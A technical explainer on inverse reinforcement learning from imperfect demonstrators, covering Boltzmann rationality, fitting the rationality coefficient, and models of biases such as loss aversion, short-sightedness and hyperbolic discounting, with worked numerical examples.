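# Inferring preferences from demonstrators whose internal reward differs from the environment's reward

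## Inferring preferences from behaviour when the demonstrator wants something else

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function, a numerical measure of what someone is trying to achieve, from a record of their behaviour. Engineers use it mostly for jobs that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and the safety of pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could specify how much weight to give each factor.

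Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields have arrived at the same formula for how people choose. The largest published application of IRL they know of is in Google Maps, where a reward function with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

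Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that IRL methods typically assume the demonstrator behaves optimally for the reward the designer wants the machine to learn. Real demonstrators have their own tastes and misread tasks, so a method that ignores this can describe the demonstrator accurately and still learn the wrong reward for the task.

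### Rewards, policies and decision processes

IRL reverses reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Both describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an MDP for taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. A state is the driver's situation, in this case one of more than 300,000 road segments. An action is a choice the driver can make, such as a left turn at the next intersection. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state. In the taxi model, the driver's action determines the next state with certainty, but a robot on a wet floor may slide off course. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

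The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. For the taxi drivers, the reward is a negative number that combines time, fuel, stress and safety, and it is zero once they reach the destination. Most MDPs also include a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The return is the discounted sum of rewards.

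A policy gives a probability for each available action in every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. In reinforcement learning the designer supplies the reward and the machine finds the policy, whereas in IRL the learner must infer the reward from behaviour produced by some policy.

### From behaviour back to reward

Ng and Russell posed this problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration.

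Abbeel and Ng avoided the difficulty by trying to match the demonstrator's return without identifying its reward. They assumed that reward is a weighted sum of known features, written r = θ·f, where f lists the features and θ their weights. In the taxi study, the features were 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. In their approach, called feature matching, the machine aims for the same expected feature totals as the demonstrator. If the totals are equal, both earn the same return under any weights, so nobody needs to know which weights are right. The algorithm finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms all the policies found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is close to zero.

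Abbeel and Ng state that the procedure may never recover the demonstrator's reward. It guarantees only that the machine performs about as well as the demonstrator, judged by the demonstrator's unknown reward. A machine that matches a mistaken demonstrator's feature totals also matches the demonstrator's losses, and it needs the right reward to do better.

Feature matching still leaves many candidate policies. Ziebart and colleagues chose among them by the principle of maximum entropy: of all the distributions over paths that match the feature totals, take the one that is least committed to any particular path. That distribution has the form

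P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all possible paths, so that the probabilities add to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. To fit the weights, the learner compares the demonstrated feature totals with those its current weights predict, moves the weights in the direction of the difference, and stops when the two agree. Ziebart and colleagues trained the model on part of a record of about 13,000 trips by 25 drivers. On trips held back for testing, its most likely route overlapped with the driver's real one for 79 per cent of the distance, against 72 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

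The Boltzmann model applies the same idea to a choice among any set of options. If option i has reward r(i), then

P(i) = exp(β·r(i)) / Σⱼ exp(β·r(j))

Here β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the choices concentrate on the best one. Taking the ratio for two options and then its logarithm gives the equation by which a learner reads rewards off choices:

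log [P(i) / P(j)] = β·(r(i) − r(j))

The choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward leaves them unchanged. Poor choices are useful because their frequency measures how much worse the poor option is. A demonstrator with infinite β would always take the best option and so reveal only that no alternative is better.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives this formula as the description that assumes the least about someone who, on average, comes within a fixed margin of the best reward. The paper also applies it beyond demonstrations, for instance to a person's decision to switch a robot off. Economists derive the same formula from a person who makes no errors but responds to influences that the observer cannot see, so the "noise" in the model need not be a failing of the demonstrator.

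In tasks with many steps, the value of an action must include what follows it. The usual equations are

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β)·log Σₐ exp(β·Q(s,a))

where s′ is the next state and E an average over where the action might lead. The demonstrator then picks action a with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s,a)). The logarithm in the second equation does real work. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. If the value of that first road is simply the value of the best route beyond it, the model splits choices evenly at the first junction, and the lone route gets 50 per cent while the others get 25 each. The logarithmic sum gives extra value to a road with two good continuations, and all three routes come out at one third.

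In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain why maximum causal entropy has replaced entropy over whole paths wherever outcomes are uncertain. Maximum causal entropy counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. The older version also counts the randomness of the world, so it favours risky actions. Gleave and Toyer say the maximum causal entropy model treats a demonstrator's suboptimal actions as random mistakes.

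### Three rewards

When the demonstrator and the designer can want different things, we need to distinguish three rewards. The environment reward is the one the designer wants learned and uses to score results. The internal reward is the one the demonstrator pursues. The inferred reward is the one the learning algorithm returns. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, write the internal reward as r + ε, where r is the environment reward and ε is a deviation from it. They associate ε with the demonstrator's accuracy and β with precision. A low β scatters choices around the demonstrator's favourite, whereas ε shifts the favourite itself in the same direction every time.

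Behaviour can depart from the environment reward for other reasons too. For example, a taxi firm might want a machine to learn routes that suit its passengers from a driver who takes the slow road along the river every day. The driver may enjoy the view, which is a difference of taste. He may misperceive the reward by overestimating how much passengers mind paying tolls. He may have a false belief about how the world works, such as thinking the bridge is closed. He may plan badly, looking only two junctions ahead. He may also miss the turn by accident, but a slip like that would not explain a daily habit.

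Taste and misperceived reward change the demonstrator's internal reward, whereas false beliefs, poor planning and slips distort only how the demonstrator acts on it. The distinction is not always clear. Someone who discounts the future too steeply values each outcome correctly when it arrives, but acts as if later outcomes were worth less. This could count as a planning fault or as part of what the person wants.

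The simplest case to write down mathematically is a demonstrator whose internal reward differs from the environment's, but this model doesn't specify why the two differ. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a demonstrator who is "slightly mistaken about the task's objective" as one who acts on a reward close to the environment's. The same mathematics would describe a demonstrator with slightly different tastes.

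A learner can infer the wrong reward when it mistakes other causes of behaviour for preferences. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy and colleagues studied users who acted nearly optimally given their beliefs about the world, but performed poorly because those beliefs were wrong. Standard IRL, which treated the beliefs as correct, learned the wrong reward. The same algorithm learned accurate rewards when the researchers first estimated the users' beliefs from their behaviour and included them in the model.

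Lapses of attention can also be mistaken for preferences. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applied ordinary IRL to data from decision-makers with limited attention, in a driving task with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. The algorithm assumed full attention, but it could add a bonus for driving over ice to the inferred reward. According to the paper, there may always be some sensible reward function that fits such behaviour adequately. The algorithm can therefore infer that a driver likes ice when the driver simply failed to notice it.

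Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman argue in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) that people's departures from optimal choice are often persistent and structured, so a model that treats them as random error may infer the wrong preferences. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019), Shah and colleagues list algorithms that instead assume a specific bias (short-sightedness, steep discounting, attitudes to risk or a bad model of the world), and warn that performance can be arbitrarily poor if the assumed bias is wrong.

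Sometimes a demonstrator who seems to want something else is actually pursuing the environment's reward. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical records that omit something the clinician could see at the time. A sound decision then looks poor, and the learner infers a misleading reward to explain it.

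### A worked example

A single choice among three options can illustrate the effect of a reward deviation. Options A, B and C have environment rewards of 2.0, 1.8 and 0. The demonstrator overvalues B by 0.5 and chooses according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Reward deviation ε | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Internal reward | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0 |
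| Share of choices | 40% | 54% | 5% |
| Share if ε were zero | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| Inferred reward (C set to 0) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0 |

The exponentials of 2.0, 2.3 and 0 are 7.39, 9.97 and 1, which add up to 18.36. The formula divides each option's exponential by this total to get its share.

A learner that knows β and has unlimited data, but assumes that the demonstrator pursues the environment reward, will infer that B beats A by 0.3, the logarithm of 54.3/40.2. In the environment reward, A beats B by 0.2, so the error is 0.5, equal to the whole deviation. A machine that maximises the inferred reward will always pick B and get a reward of 1.8 instead of the possible 2.0. This is very slightly better than the demonstrator's average of about 1.78, because the machine has the same bias but doesn't make the demonstrator's random slips.

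Starting the learner with the true environment rewards as its first guess would not help. It would predict shares of 51, 42 and 7 per cent, but the demonstrator chooses A less often and B more often than that. The fitting procedure would therefore lower its estimate of A's reward and raise its estimate of B's until the predictions matched the data.

The fit does not reveal the error either. Three options have two independent shares and two independent differences in reward, so some set of rewards reproduces any nonzero shares exactly. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2023) explain in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with unlimited data, a learner converges on a reward for which its assumed model of the demonstrator reproduces the observed behaviour, whether or not that model is true. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans note that machine learning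 is good at predicting observable quantities, but that this does not ensure correct inferences about unobserved ones, such as preferences.

More data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. After 100 choices, a typical estimate of B's lead over A is 0.3, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.1 to 0.7, so A could still be slightly better. After 10,000 choices, the interval is 0.26 to 0.34. Assuming a different β would not correct the ranking either. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a mismatch in β only rescales the reward. With β set at 2, the learner would still put B ahead, by 0.15.

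Whether the inferred reward is mistaken depends on whose reward is the target. Skalse and Abate distinguish two motives for IRL, which are getting a machine to imitate a skilled performance and finding out what a person really wants. Suppose B is the river road. If the driver likes the view and the machine will be driving him home, the inferred reward is correct, and a designer who changed it would be overriding his preference. If the machine will work for the taxi firm, the inferred reward is wrong by 0.5. And if the driver favours the road only because he has misjudged how much passengers dislike tolls, he might well reject the extra 0.5 himself once told. The choice shares are 40, 54 and 5 per cent in all three cases, so they can't show which one applies.

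Researchers have responded in five ways. Some treat every departure from optimal behaviour as random error, while others specify the distortion in advance. A third group estimates one shared reward together with a personal deviation for each demonstrator, and a fourth gathers evidence beyond the demonstrations. Others, such as Kim and colleagues, set a limit on how much reward the demonstrator loses without modelling the cause. Researchers disagree about whether a mistaken reward can be distinguished from a different preference, and about how much a wrong model of the demonstrator harms the inference.

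## Treating every departure as random error

The simplest way to handle an imperfect demonstrator is to keep the Boltzmann model and fit only its rationality coefficient, β. The learner treats everything the demonstrator does wrong as noise and estimates how much noise there is. Someone who gives careless demonstrations gets a low β, and the learner draws weaker conclusions from their choices.

There is a good case for this. A single number takes far less data to estimate than a theory of someone's biases, and because the same formula covers many kinds of feedback, as Jeon and colleagues showed, a learner can combine them in one calculation. Getting the size of the rewards wrong may not matter much either. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a machine looking for the best response needs only a reward that puts the responses in the right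 order. (Bradley–Terry is the statisticians' name for the Boltzmann model with two options.)

The formula is also less arbitrary than it looks. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, sets out an argument that goes back to Luce in 1959. Suppose the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on offer, and better options are always likelier. Write ψ(d) for the odds when the difference is d. If A beats B by d₁ and B beats C by d₂, the odds of A over C are the product of the other two, so

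ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

Only an exponential satisfies this equation and rises with d, so ψ(d) = exp(β·d), which is the Boltzmann model. Pitis lists other derivations of the same formula, including one from economics in which people give up some utility to learn about their options.

### The noise behind the formula

Another derivation shows what kind of error the model describes. Suppose the demonstrator values each option at its reward plus an error, draws new errors at every choice, and takes the option with the highest resulting value. The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that often describes the largest of many random quantities. An error with scale 1/β falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−βx)).

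If option i looks worth x, it wins when all the others look worth less. Multiplying the probability density of the first event by the probability of the second gives

β·exp(−β(x − r(i)))·exp(−S·exp(−βx)), where S = Σⱼ exp(β·r(j))

Substituting t = exp(−βx) and integrating over all x leaves exp(β·r(i)) times the integral of exp(−S·t) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Therefore

P(i) = exp(β·r(i)) / S

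This is the Boltzmann model again, and β is now the inverse of the noise scale. Rawat and Rust extend the derivation to tasks with many steps. They assume that the errors average zero in every state, and that the next errors depend only on the next state, not on the present errors. Under these assumptions, a driver who overrates the river road today is no more likely to overrate it tomorrow.

The model therefore covers deviations that average out. At β = 1, a single error has a standard deviation of 1.28, while the average of 10,000 such errors has a standard deviation of 0.013. Averaging over 10,000 choices does not reduce a constant difference of 0.5 between the demonstrator's internal reward and the environment's reward.

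Some fresh noise is harmful, though. Pitis cites Yellott's 1977 theorem that, with three or more options and independent errors from a single distribution, only Gumbel errors keep the odds between two options unaffected by the others. Human errors may not be Gumbel. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) tested a method that assumes Bradley–Terry, using choices with other families and levels of noise, and found the results fairly robust.

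Noise does more harm when it is unequal. *AnyRank* (2026) compares three policies by their results. The first two succeed on 30 and 70 per cent of attempts, and the third reliably scores 0.85. The second policy beats the third whenever it succeeds, so it wins about 70 per cent of their comparisons despite its lower average. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the second policy first, and more data only increases confidence in this wrong ranking.

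Errors can also be shared between similar options. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase one another. The Boltzmann formula gives the paraphrases a combined 91 per cent of the choices. A person who saw only two distinct answers might pick the odd one out half the time and each paraphrase 5 per cent of the time. A learner using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would then conclude that the odd one out was better than each paraphrase by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 50/5, even though all eleven were equally good.

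### Fitting the rationality coefficient

As Pitis notes, choices alone determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, not β itself. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) therefore estimate β in a calibration phase. They tell the person which reward to pursue, record what the person does, and take the β that makes those choices most likely. They fit a separate β for demonstrations, for comparisons between two trajectories and for emergency stops, because some kinds of feedback are harder to give than others.

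Ghosal and colleagues simulated people moving around a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, where the reward depended on the colour. The learner saw five pieces of feedback for each of four calibration rewards, then five more for an unknown reward that it had to infer. They scored the learner by normalised regret, which is 0 if a machine trained on the inferred reward does as well as possible and 1 if it does no better than a random policy.

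When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1, a learner that assumed β = 1 did badly. A learner with a fitted β did about as well as one that knew the true value. When people were less noisy than β = 1, assuming β = 1 did little harm.

This asymmetry comes from how a learner interprets a slip. Suppose someone accidentally takes an option worth 2.0 less than the best one. Under the true reward, the model gives this choice a probability of at most exp(−2β), which is about 1 in 7 if the learner assumes β = 1 but about 1 in 22,000 if it assumes β = 5. At the higher value, the learner will reject the true reward sooner than treat the choice as a slip. A learner that assumes too low a β mostly just learns more slowly, although Ghosal and colleagues found that underestimating β increased the error in the reward values even where the resulting behaviour was good.

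Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a newer method in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They tested every pairing of four true values of β with the same four assumed values, and repeated the experiment 30 times. Slightly underestimating β worked better than overestimating it, and with few demonstrations, deliberately underestimating it worked best.

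Ghosal and colleagues also considered demonstrators whose errors were systematic. Some were short-sighted, some gave too much weight to the most intense moment of an experience, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β to their demonstrations reduced regret for the first two biases. When demonstrators had both, regret fell from 0.37 under the default to 0.11, not far from the 0.05 of a learner that knew the exact biases. Fitting did not help with optimism or pessimism. The gap between the fitted learner and the one that knew the biases was often large.

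A noise parameter can help with a systematic bias partly because it stops the learner from treating biased behaviour as strong evidence of what the demonstrator wants. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default β to 0.5 for short-sighted demonstrators, the default learner did nearly as well as the fitted one, and when they raised it to 5, it did worse. However, a model that fits the behaviour well does not always reveal the reward. For extremely short-sighted demonstrators, the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour almost perfectly and β stayed stable across rewards, but many different rewards explained the behaviour equally well.

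Seven real people then each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult. The grid moved at six steps a second, and anyone who failed to press a key kept sliding in the same direction. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because a fitted β can show that someone's demonstrations are unreliable, and the learner can then request comparisons instead. With so few participants, these figures are only a rough guide. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) goes further and lets β vary from one comparison to the next.

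These results are encouraging, but they do not cover a demonstrator whose internal reward differs from the environment's. The participants could see the reward on screen and were trying to earn it. The simulated biases affected planning and expectations, but not the tile rewards. Calibration also depends on people adopting whatever reward the researcher gives them.

### Outperforming a noisy demonstrator

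In *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, Huo, Wang and Xu (2023) do place the error in the reward. Their demonstrator pursues the environment reward plus Gumbel noise, which they attribute to limited attention, inaccurate cognition and observation errors. They draw new noise at every choice, so the demonstrator's policy again takes the Boltzmann form.

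LERP learns a reward without estimating β. It first trains a copy of the demonstrator by supervised learning, then replaces a growing share of the copy's actions with random ones. It assumes that runs with more random actions earn less reward, so it can rank them without human labels. It then fits a reward that reproduces the ranking and trains a new agent on that reward. An earlier method, D-REX, worked the same way but ignored how much two runs differed in noise. LERP divides the difference in predicted reward between two runs by √(log η₁ − log η₂), where η₁ and η₂ are the shares of random actions in the noisier and the cleaner run. This gives more weight to pairs with similar noise levels.

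Huo and colleagues tested LERP on five simulated robots and seven Atari games. On 10 of the 12 tasks, it outperformed the other imitation methods they compared. Averaged over all tasks, its agents scored 117 per cent above the average demonstration and 86 per cent above the best one. The learned reward ranked 82 per cent of similar pairs correctly, compared with 76 per cent for D-REX.

A machine can evidently do much better than an unskilled demonstrator, but the demonstrators here were reinforcement learning agents that the researchers had trained on the true reward and stopped early. A person who misjudges a reward because of limited attention may well misjudge it in the same direction every time, and LERP's noise model does not allow for that.

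In the three-option example, the demonstrator overvalues B by 0.5 and so prefers it to the better option, A. If a copy of this demonstrator makes half its choices at random, A's share falls from 40 to 37 per cent, B's falls from 54 to 44, and C's rises from 5 to 19. The noisier copy earns less, as LERP assumes. But B loses 10 percentage points and A only 3, so a reward fitted to favour the original demonstrator will wrongly be higher for B than for A.

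### When the deviation does not average out

Fitting β fails on the same example, because changing β among positive values rescales B's inferred lead over A but never puts A ahead. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 doubles the lead to 0.6, because a noisier person would need a stronger preference to produce the same split. Jeon and colleagues allow a negative β for an "anti-rational" person, which would put A ahead of B but would also make C the best of the three.

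Calibration might not catch the problem. If the designer fits β to these choices using the known environment rewards, the best fit is 1.02, almost exactly the demonstrator's real β of 1. This happens because the demonstrator takes B more often and C less often than an unbiased person would, and the two effects on average reward nearly cancel. The learner would trust a demonstrator who is wrong about the choice that matters. If only A and B were available, the best fit would be zero (ruling out negative values), and the learner would ignore the demonstrator, which is safer but teaches it nothing.

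A low β can still prevent overconfidence if the learner starts with a prior over the size of the rewards. Suppose its prior for the reward gap between A and B is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After 100 choices, it would put the probability that B is better at 92 per cent if it assumed β = 1, but at 73 per cent if it assumed β = 0.1, which leaves more room for other evidence to change the answer. After 10,000 choices, it would be practically certain that B is better in both cases.

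*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly fit a systematic habit, such as a preference for concise answers. The habit reverses the ranking of two options only when it outweighs the difference in reward that the person attends to. In the example, the demonstrator overvalues B by 0.5, which outweighs A's lead of 0.2. If the demonstrator overvalued B by only 0.1, A would stay ahead and the machine would choose correctly. Treating departures as noise is therefore reasonable when a designer expects fixed deviations to be smaller than the differences that matter.

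The assumption of fresh errors can also spoil predictions when the reward is known. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who takes a slower route to work four days running. The Boltzmann model still predicts the fastest route on day five, because it treats the four detours as unrelated accidents. In some environments, they found, it predicted people no better than a random baseline. Their alternative applies the exponential formula to whole policies:

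P(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π))

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. The person in effect draws one policy and keeps to it, so each detour makes another more likely. In the cooking game Overcooked, this predicted human players far more accurately than the ordinary model. But Laidlaw and Dragan gave their model the reward in advance, which is how it could classify a habit as an error. A learner that has to infer the reward could explain the same four detours by a liking for the slower route.

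## Specifying the distortion in advance

A learner inferring a reward can treat a habit as an error only if it knows which errors to expect. Psychologists have catalogued many such errors. People give in to nearby temptations, overestimate their luck, and mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it. Some researchers build a known bias into the model of the demonstrator. The learner then looks for the reward that would lead someone with that bias to behave as the demonstrator did. If the model has the right bias, the learner can correct for errors that are always in the same direction, which no rationality coefficient can do.

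### Altering the Bellman update

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, built a family of biased demonstrators from the Bellman update, the standard calculation behind an optimal policy. It works out V(s), the best return available from each state, by repeated revision:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′|s,a)·[r(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′)]

The calculation starts with V at zero everywhere. For each action in a state, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, averaging over the states that might come next. It keeps the value of the best action and repeats this until the values settle. Each round carries the value of a reward one step further back. If a reward of 10 lies two steps ahead and γ is 0.9, the first round gives a value of 10 to the state just before the reward, and the second gives 9 to the state before that.

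A person could go wrong in any part of this formula. Chan and colleagues changed one part at a time and kept the others fixed.

| Part of the update | Replacement | Human tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Average weighted by exp(β × value) | Random error |
| Probability P | Pⁿ, rescaled to add to one | Misjudging one's control over events |
| Probability P | P·exp(ω·(r + γV)), rescaled | Optimism (ω > 0) or pessimism (ω < 0) |
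| Reward r | f(r) | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale |
| Sum r + γV | Larger of r and (1 − α)·r + α·V | Judging an experience by its peak |
| Discount factor γ | A smaller γ, or only h rounds of updating | Short-sightedness |
| Sum r + γV | (r + V)/(1 + kV) | Discounting the near future most steeply |

With a large n, for example, the demonstrator plans as if the most likely outcome were certain. If planning stops after h rounds, the demonstrator ignores everything more than h steps away.

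### A distorted reward

Replacing r with f(r) produces a demonstrator who plans perfectly, but for the wrong rewards. The internal reward is f(r), and the reward deviation is ε = f(r) − r. Chan and colleagues took their f from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses:

f(r) = ln(1 + r) for gains (r > 0)

f(r) = 0 for r = 0

f(r) = −c·ln(1 + |r|) for losses (r < 0)

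The logarithm compresses large amounts, and c sets how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases.

Increasing the environment reward from 0 to 1 raises the internal reward by ln 2 − ln 1, or about 0.69. Increasing it from 100 to 101 raises the internal reward by ln 102 − ln 101, or about 0.01, so the first increase feels about seventy times as large to the demonstrator. The logarithm never reduces a difference to zero, so it does not describe people who fail to notice small differences.

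Because f increases with r, the demonstrator ranks any two single rewards correctly. It can still rank plans incorrectly, because it adds up distorted values. Suppose one route brings a single reward of 10 and another brings two rewards of 4, with no discounting. The first route is better, with a total of 10 against 8, but the demonstrator values it at ln 11 ≈ 2.40 and the second at 2·ln 5 ≈ 3.22, so it prefers the second. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 would take the better route 31 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent without the distortion. The same reversal happens if the two rewards of 4 are replaced by two equal rewards of any size between 2.32 and 5.

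Loss aversion can also make the demonstrator reject a route that is worth taking. A route that gains 10 and then loses 6 is worth 4, but with c = 2 the demonstrator values it at 2.40 − 2·ln 7 = −1.49 and would rather stay at home. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 published estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient and found a mean of 1.955. This is only a rough guide to the size of c, because the meaning of c depends on the curve used with it.

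A learner that knows f can in principle reverse it, using r = exp(f(r)) − 1 for gains. However, choices between single rewards reveal only differences in internal reward, and the same difference can correspond to very different environment rewards. An internal difference of 0.5 corresponds to an environment difference of 0.65 if the worse option has a reward of 0, but 7.1 if it has a reward of 10. The learner therefore also needs to know the environment reward of at least one option.

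The learner also needs the right β. With undistorted rewards, a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, but here it also changes their relative sizes. Suppose the learner knows f and knows which outcome is worth zero, but assumes β = 2 when the truth is 1. It will halve every internal reward before reversing the logarithm. The reward of 10 then comes out as 2.32 and each reward of 4 as 1.24, so the pair totals 2.47 and the learner still prefers it, even though its true total is only 8.

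This kind of distortion can also describe only some demonstrators. Two outcomes with the same environment reward always get the same deviation, and the demonstrator always prefers a single outcome with a higher environment reward to one with a lower reward. No increasing f could produce the demonstrator in the earlier three-option example, who prefers B at 1.8 to A at 2.0. An increasing f also couldn't describe a driver who likes the river road for its view, because that preference doesn't depend on the size of the environment reward.

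### When a known bias helps

Chan and colleagues tested their biased demonstrators in simulation. They could not assign biases to human volunteers, and they would have had no independent record of what the volunteers wanted.

The first experiments used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Every action led to one of two randomly chosen states. Three of the states carried rewards, and each reward had four possible sizes, which made 64 possible reward functions. The learner was given 3, 15 or 30 steps of the demonstrator's behaviour, along with the type and strength of the demonstrator's bias. It used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward function.

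The measure of success was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to the true reward, so lower is better. A learner that assigns equal probability to 64 rewards has a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.16. If it assigns a probability of one half to the true reward, its log loss is about 0.69.

Chan and colleagues found that, given enough data, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that taught the learner more than perfectly rational behaviour did. They had expected rational behaviour to be the most informative. With 30 steps, a strongly optimistic demonstrator (ω = 3.16) was the most informative, followed by one who underestimated their control over events (n = 0.1) and a Boltzmann demonstrator (β = 10).

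Their second environment shows why this can happen. It was a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. When the larger reward was 4, a rational demonstrator detoured around a hole to reach it whether the smaller reward was 1 or 0, so the path did not show which value the smaller reward had. A demonstrator who looked only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward when it was worth 1 but not when it was worth 0. The results across biases were similar to those in the random problems.

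Loss aversion may be the exception because it leaves planning intact. The demonstrator still plans perfectly for f(r), so the learner faces an ordinary rational demonstrator with relabelled rewards. There is no general reason for the relabelling to make different rewards produce more varied behaviour. Unfortunately, loss aversion is also the bias that most directly represents a difference between the internal and environment rewards.

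In the third environment, a simulated driver merged between two slower cars. The reward put one of four possible weights on keeping up speed, so a learner with no information would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four weights, and the log loss was 1.383. Drivers who planned three steps ahead overtook by leaving the road when they cared enough about speed, which lowered the log loss to 0.690. With drivers who planned five steps ahead, it was 0.824. A more practical algorithm, which returned a single best estimate of the reward, also did better with the short-sighted drivers.

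Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. But an informative demonstration can still be a bad one, as it was when the drivers left the road. The benefit also requires the learner to have a precise model of the bias, which it was given here.

### When the assumed bias is wrong

Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume that every demonstrator followed the Boltzmann model with β = 10. In the random problems and the driving task, this assumption did far more harm than any of the biases had done when the learner's model accounted for them. The learner's log loss could be higher than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior.

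In the grid, a demonstrator who can see only four steps ahead takes the nearby reward because the distant one is out of sight. The Boltzmann learner assumes that the demonstrator compared the two, and infers that the distant reward can't be much larger. Every further demonstration of the same kind strengthens the mistake. A learner that gives the true reward a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a log loss of 6.9, much worse than the 4.16 it started with.

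Two features of the test weaken this finding as evidence against the Boltzmann model. First, Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, and Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. A learner with a fitted β might well have beaten the prior. Second, the test used log loss, which penalizes confidence in the wrong reward even when a machine trained on that reward would behave well.

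More encouragingly, the model of the bias could be approximate. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than the Boltzmann learner. The same was true when the demonstrator looked a fixed number of steps ahead but the learner assumed steep discounting, and vice versa. But these two biases are similar, since both are forms of short-sightedness. Theorems about the worst case give less favorable results for approximate models.

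### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* models demonstrators who may have false beliefs or use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd. The learner infers the demonstrator's preferences along with whether the demonstrator is biased and how strongly.

This form of discounting makes people change their minds. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut shop is worth 6, and a vegetarian café two steps further on is worth 10. Ten steps before the doughnut shop, the shop's discounted value is 6/11 ≈ 0.55 and the café's is 10/13 ≈ 0.77, so the person sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the values are 6 and 10/3 ≈ 3.33, so the person goes in.

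People respond to this differently depending on whether they anticipate it. A "Naive" person plans as if today's discounting will still apply tomorrow, so they walk past the doughnut shop and give in to temptation, even though they prefer the café. A "Sophisticated" person has the same preference but predicts the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The learner considers every combination of preferences, beliefs, type of planner, discount rate k and amount of random noise, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each given the observed route.

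When someone heads for the café but ends up with doughnuts, the learner infers that either their choices are very noisy or they are Naive. If they are Naive, they must value the café more than the doughnuts, since they set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. The long route is also ambiguous if a noodle shop near the café is closed. The person may have been avoiding temptation, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

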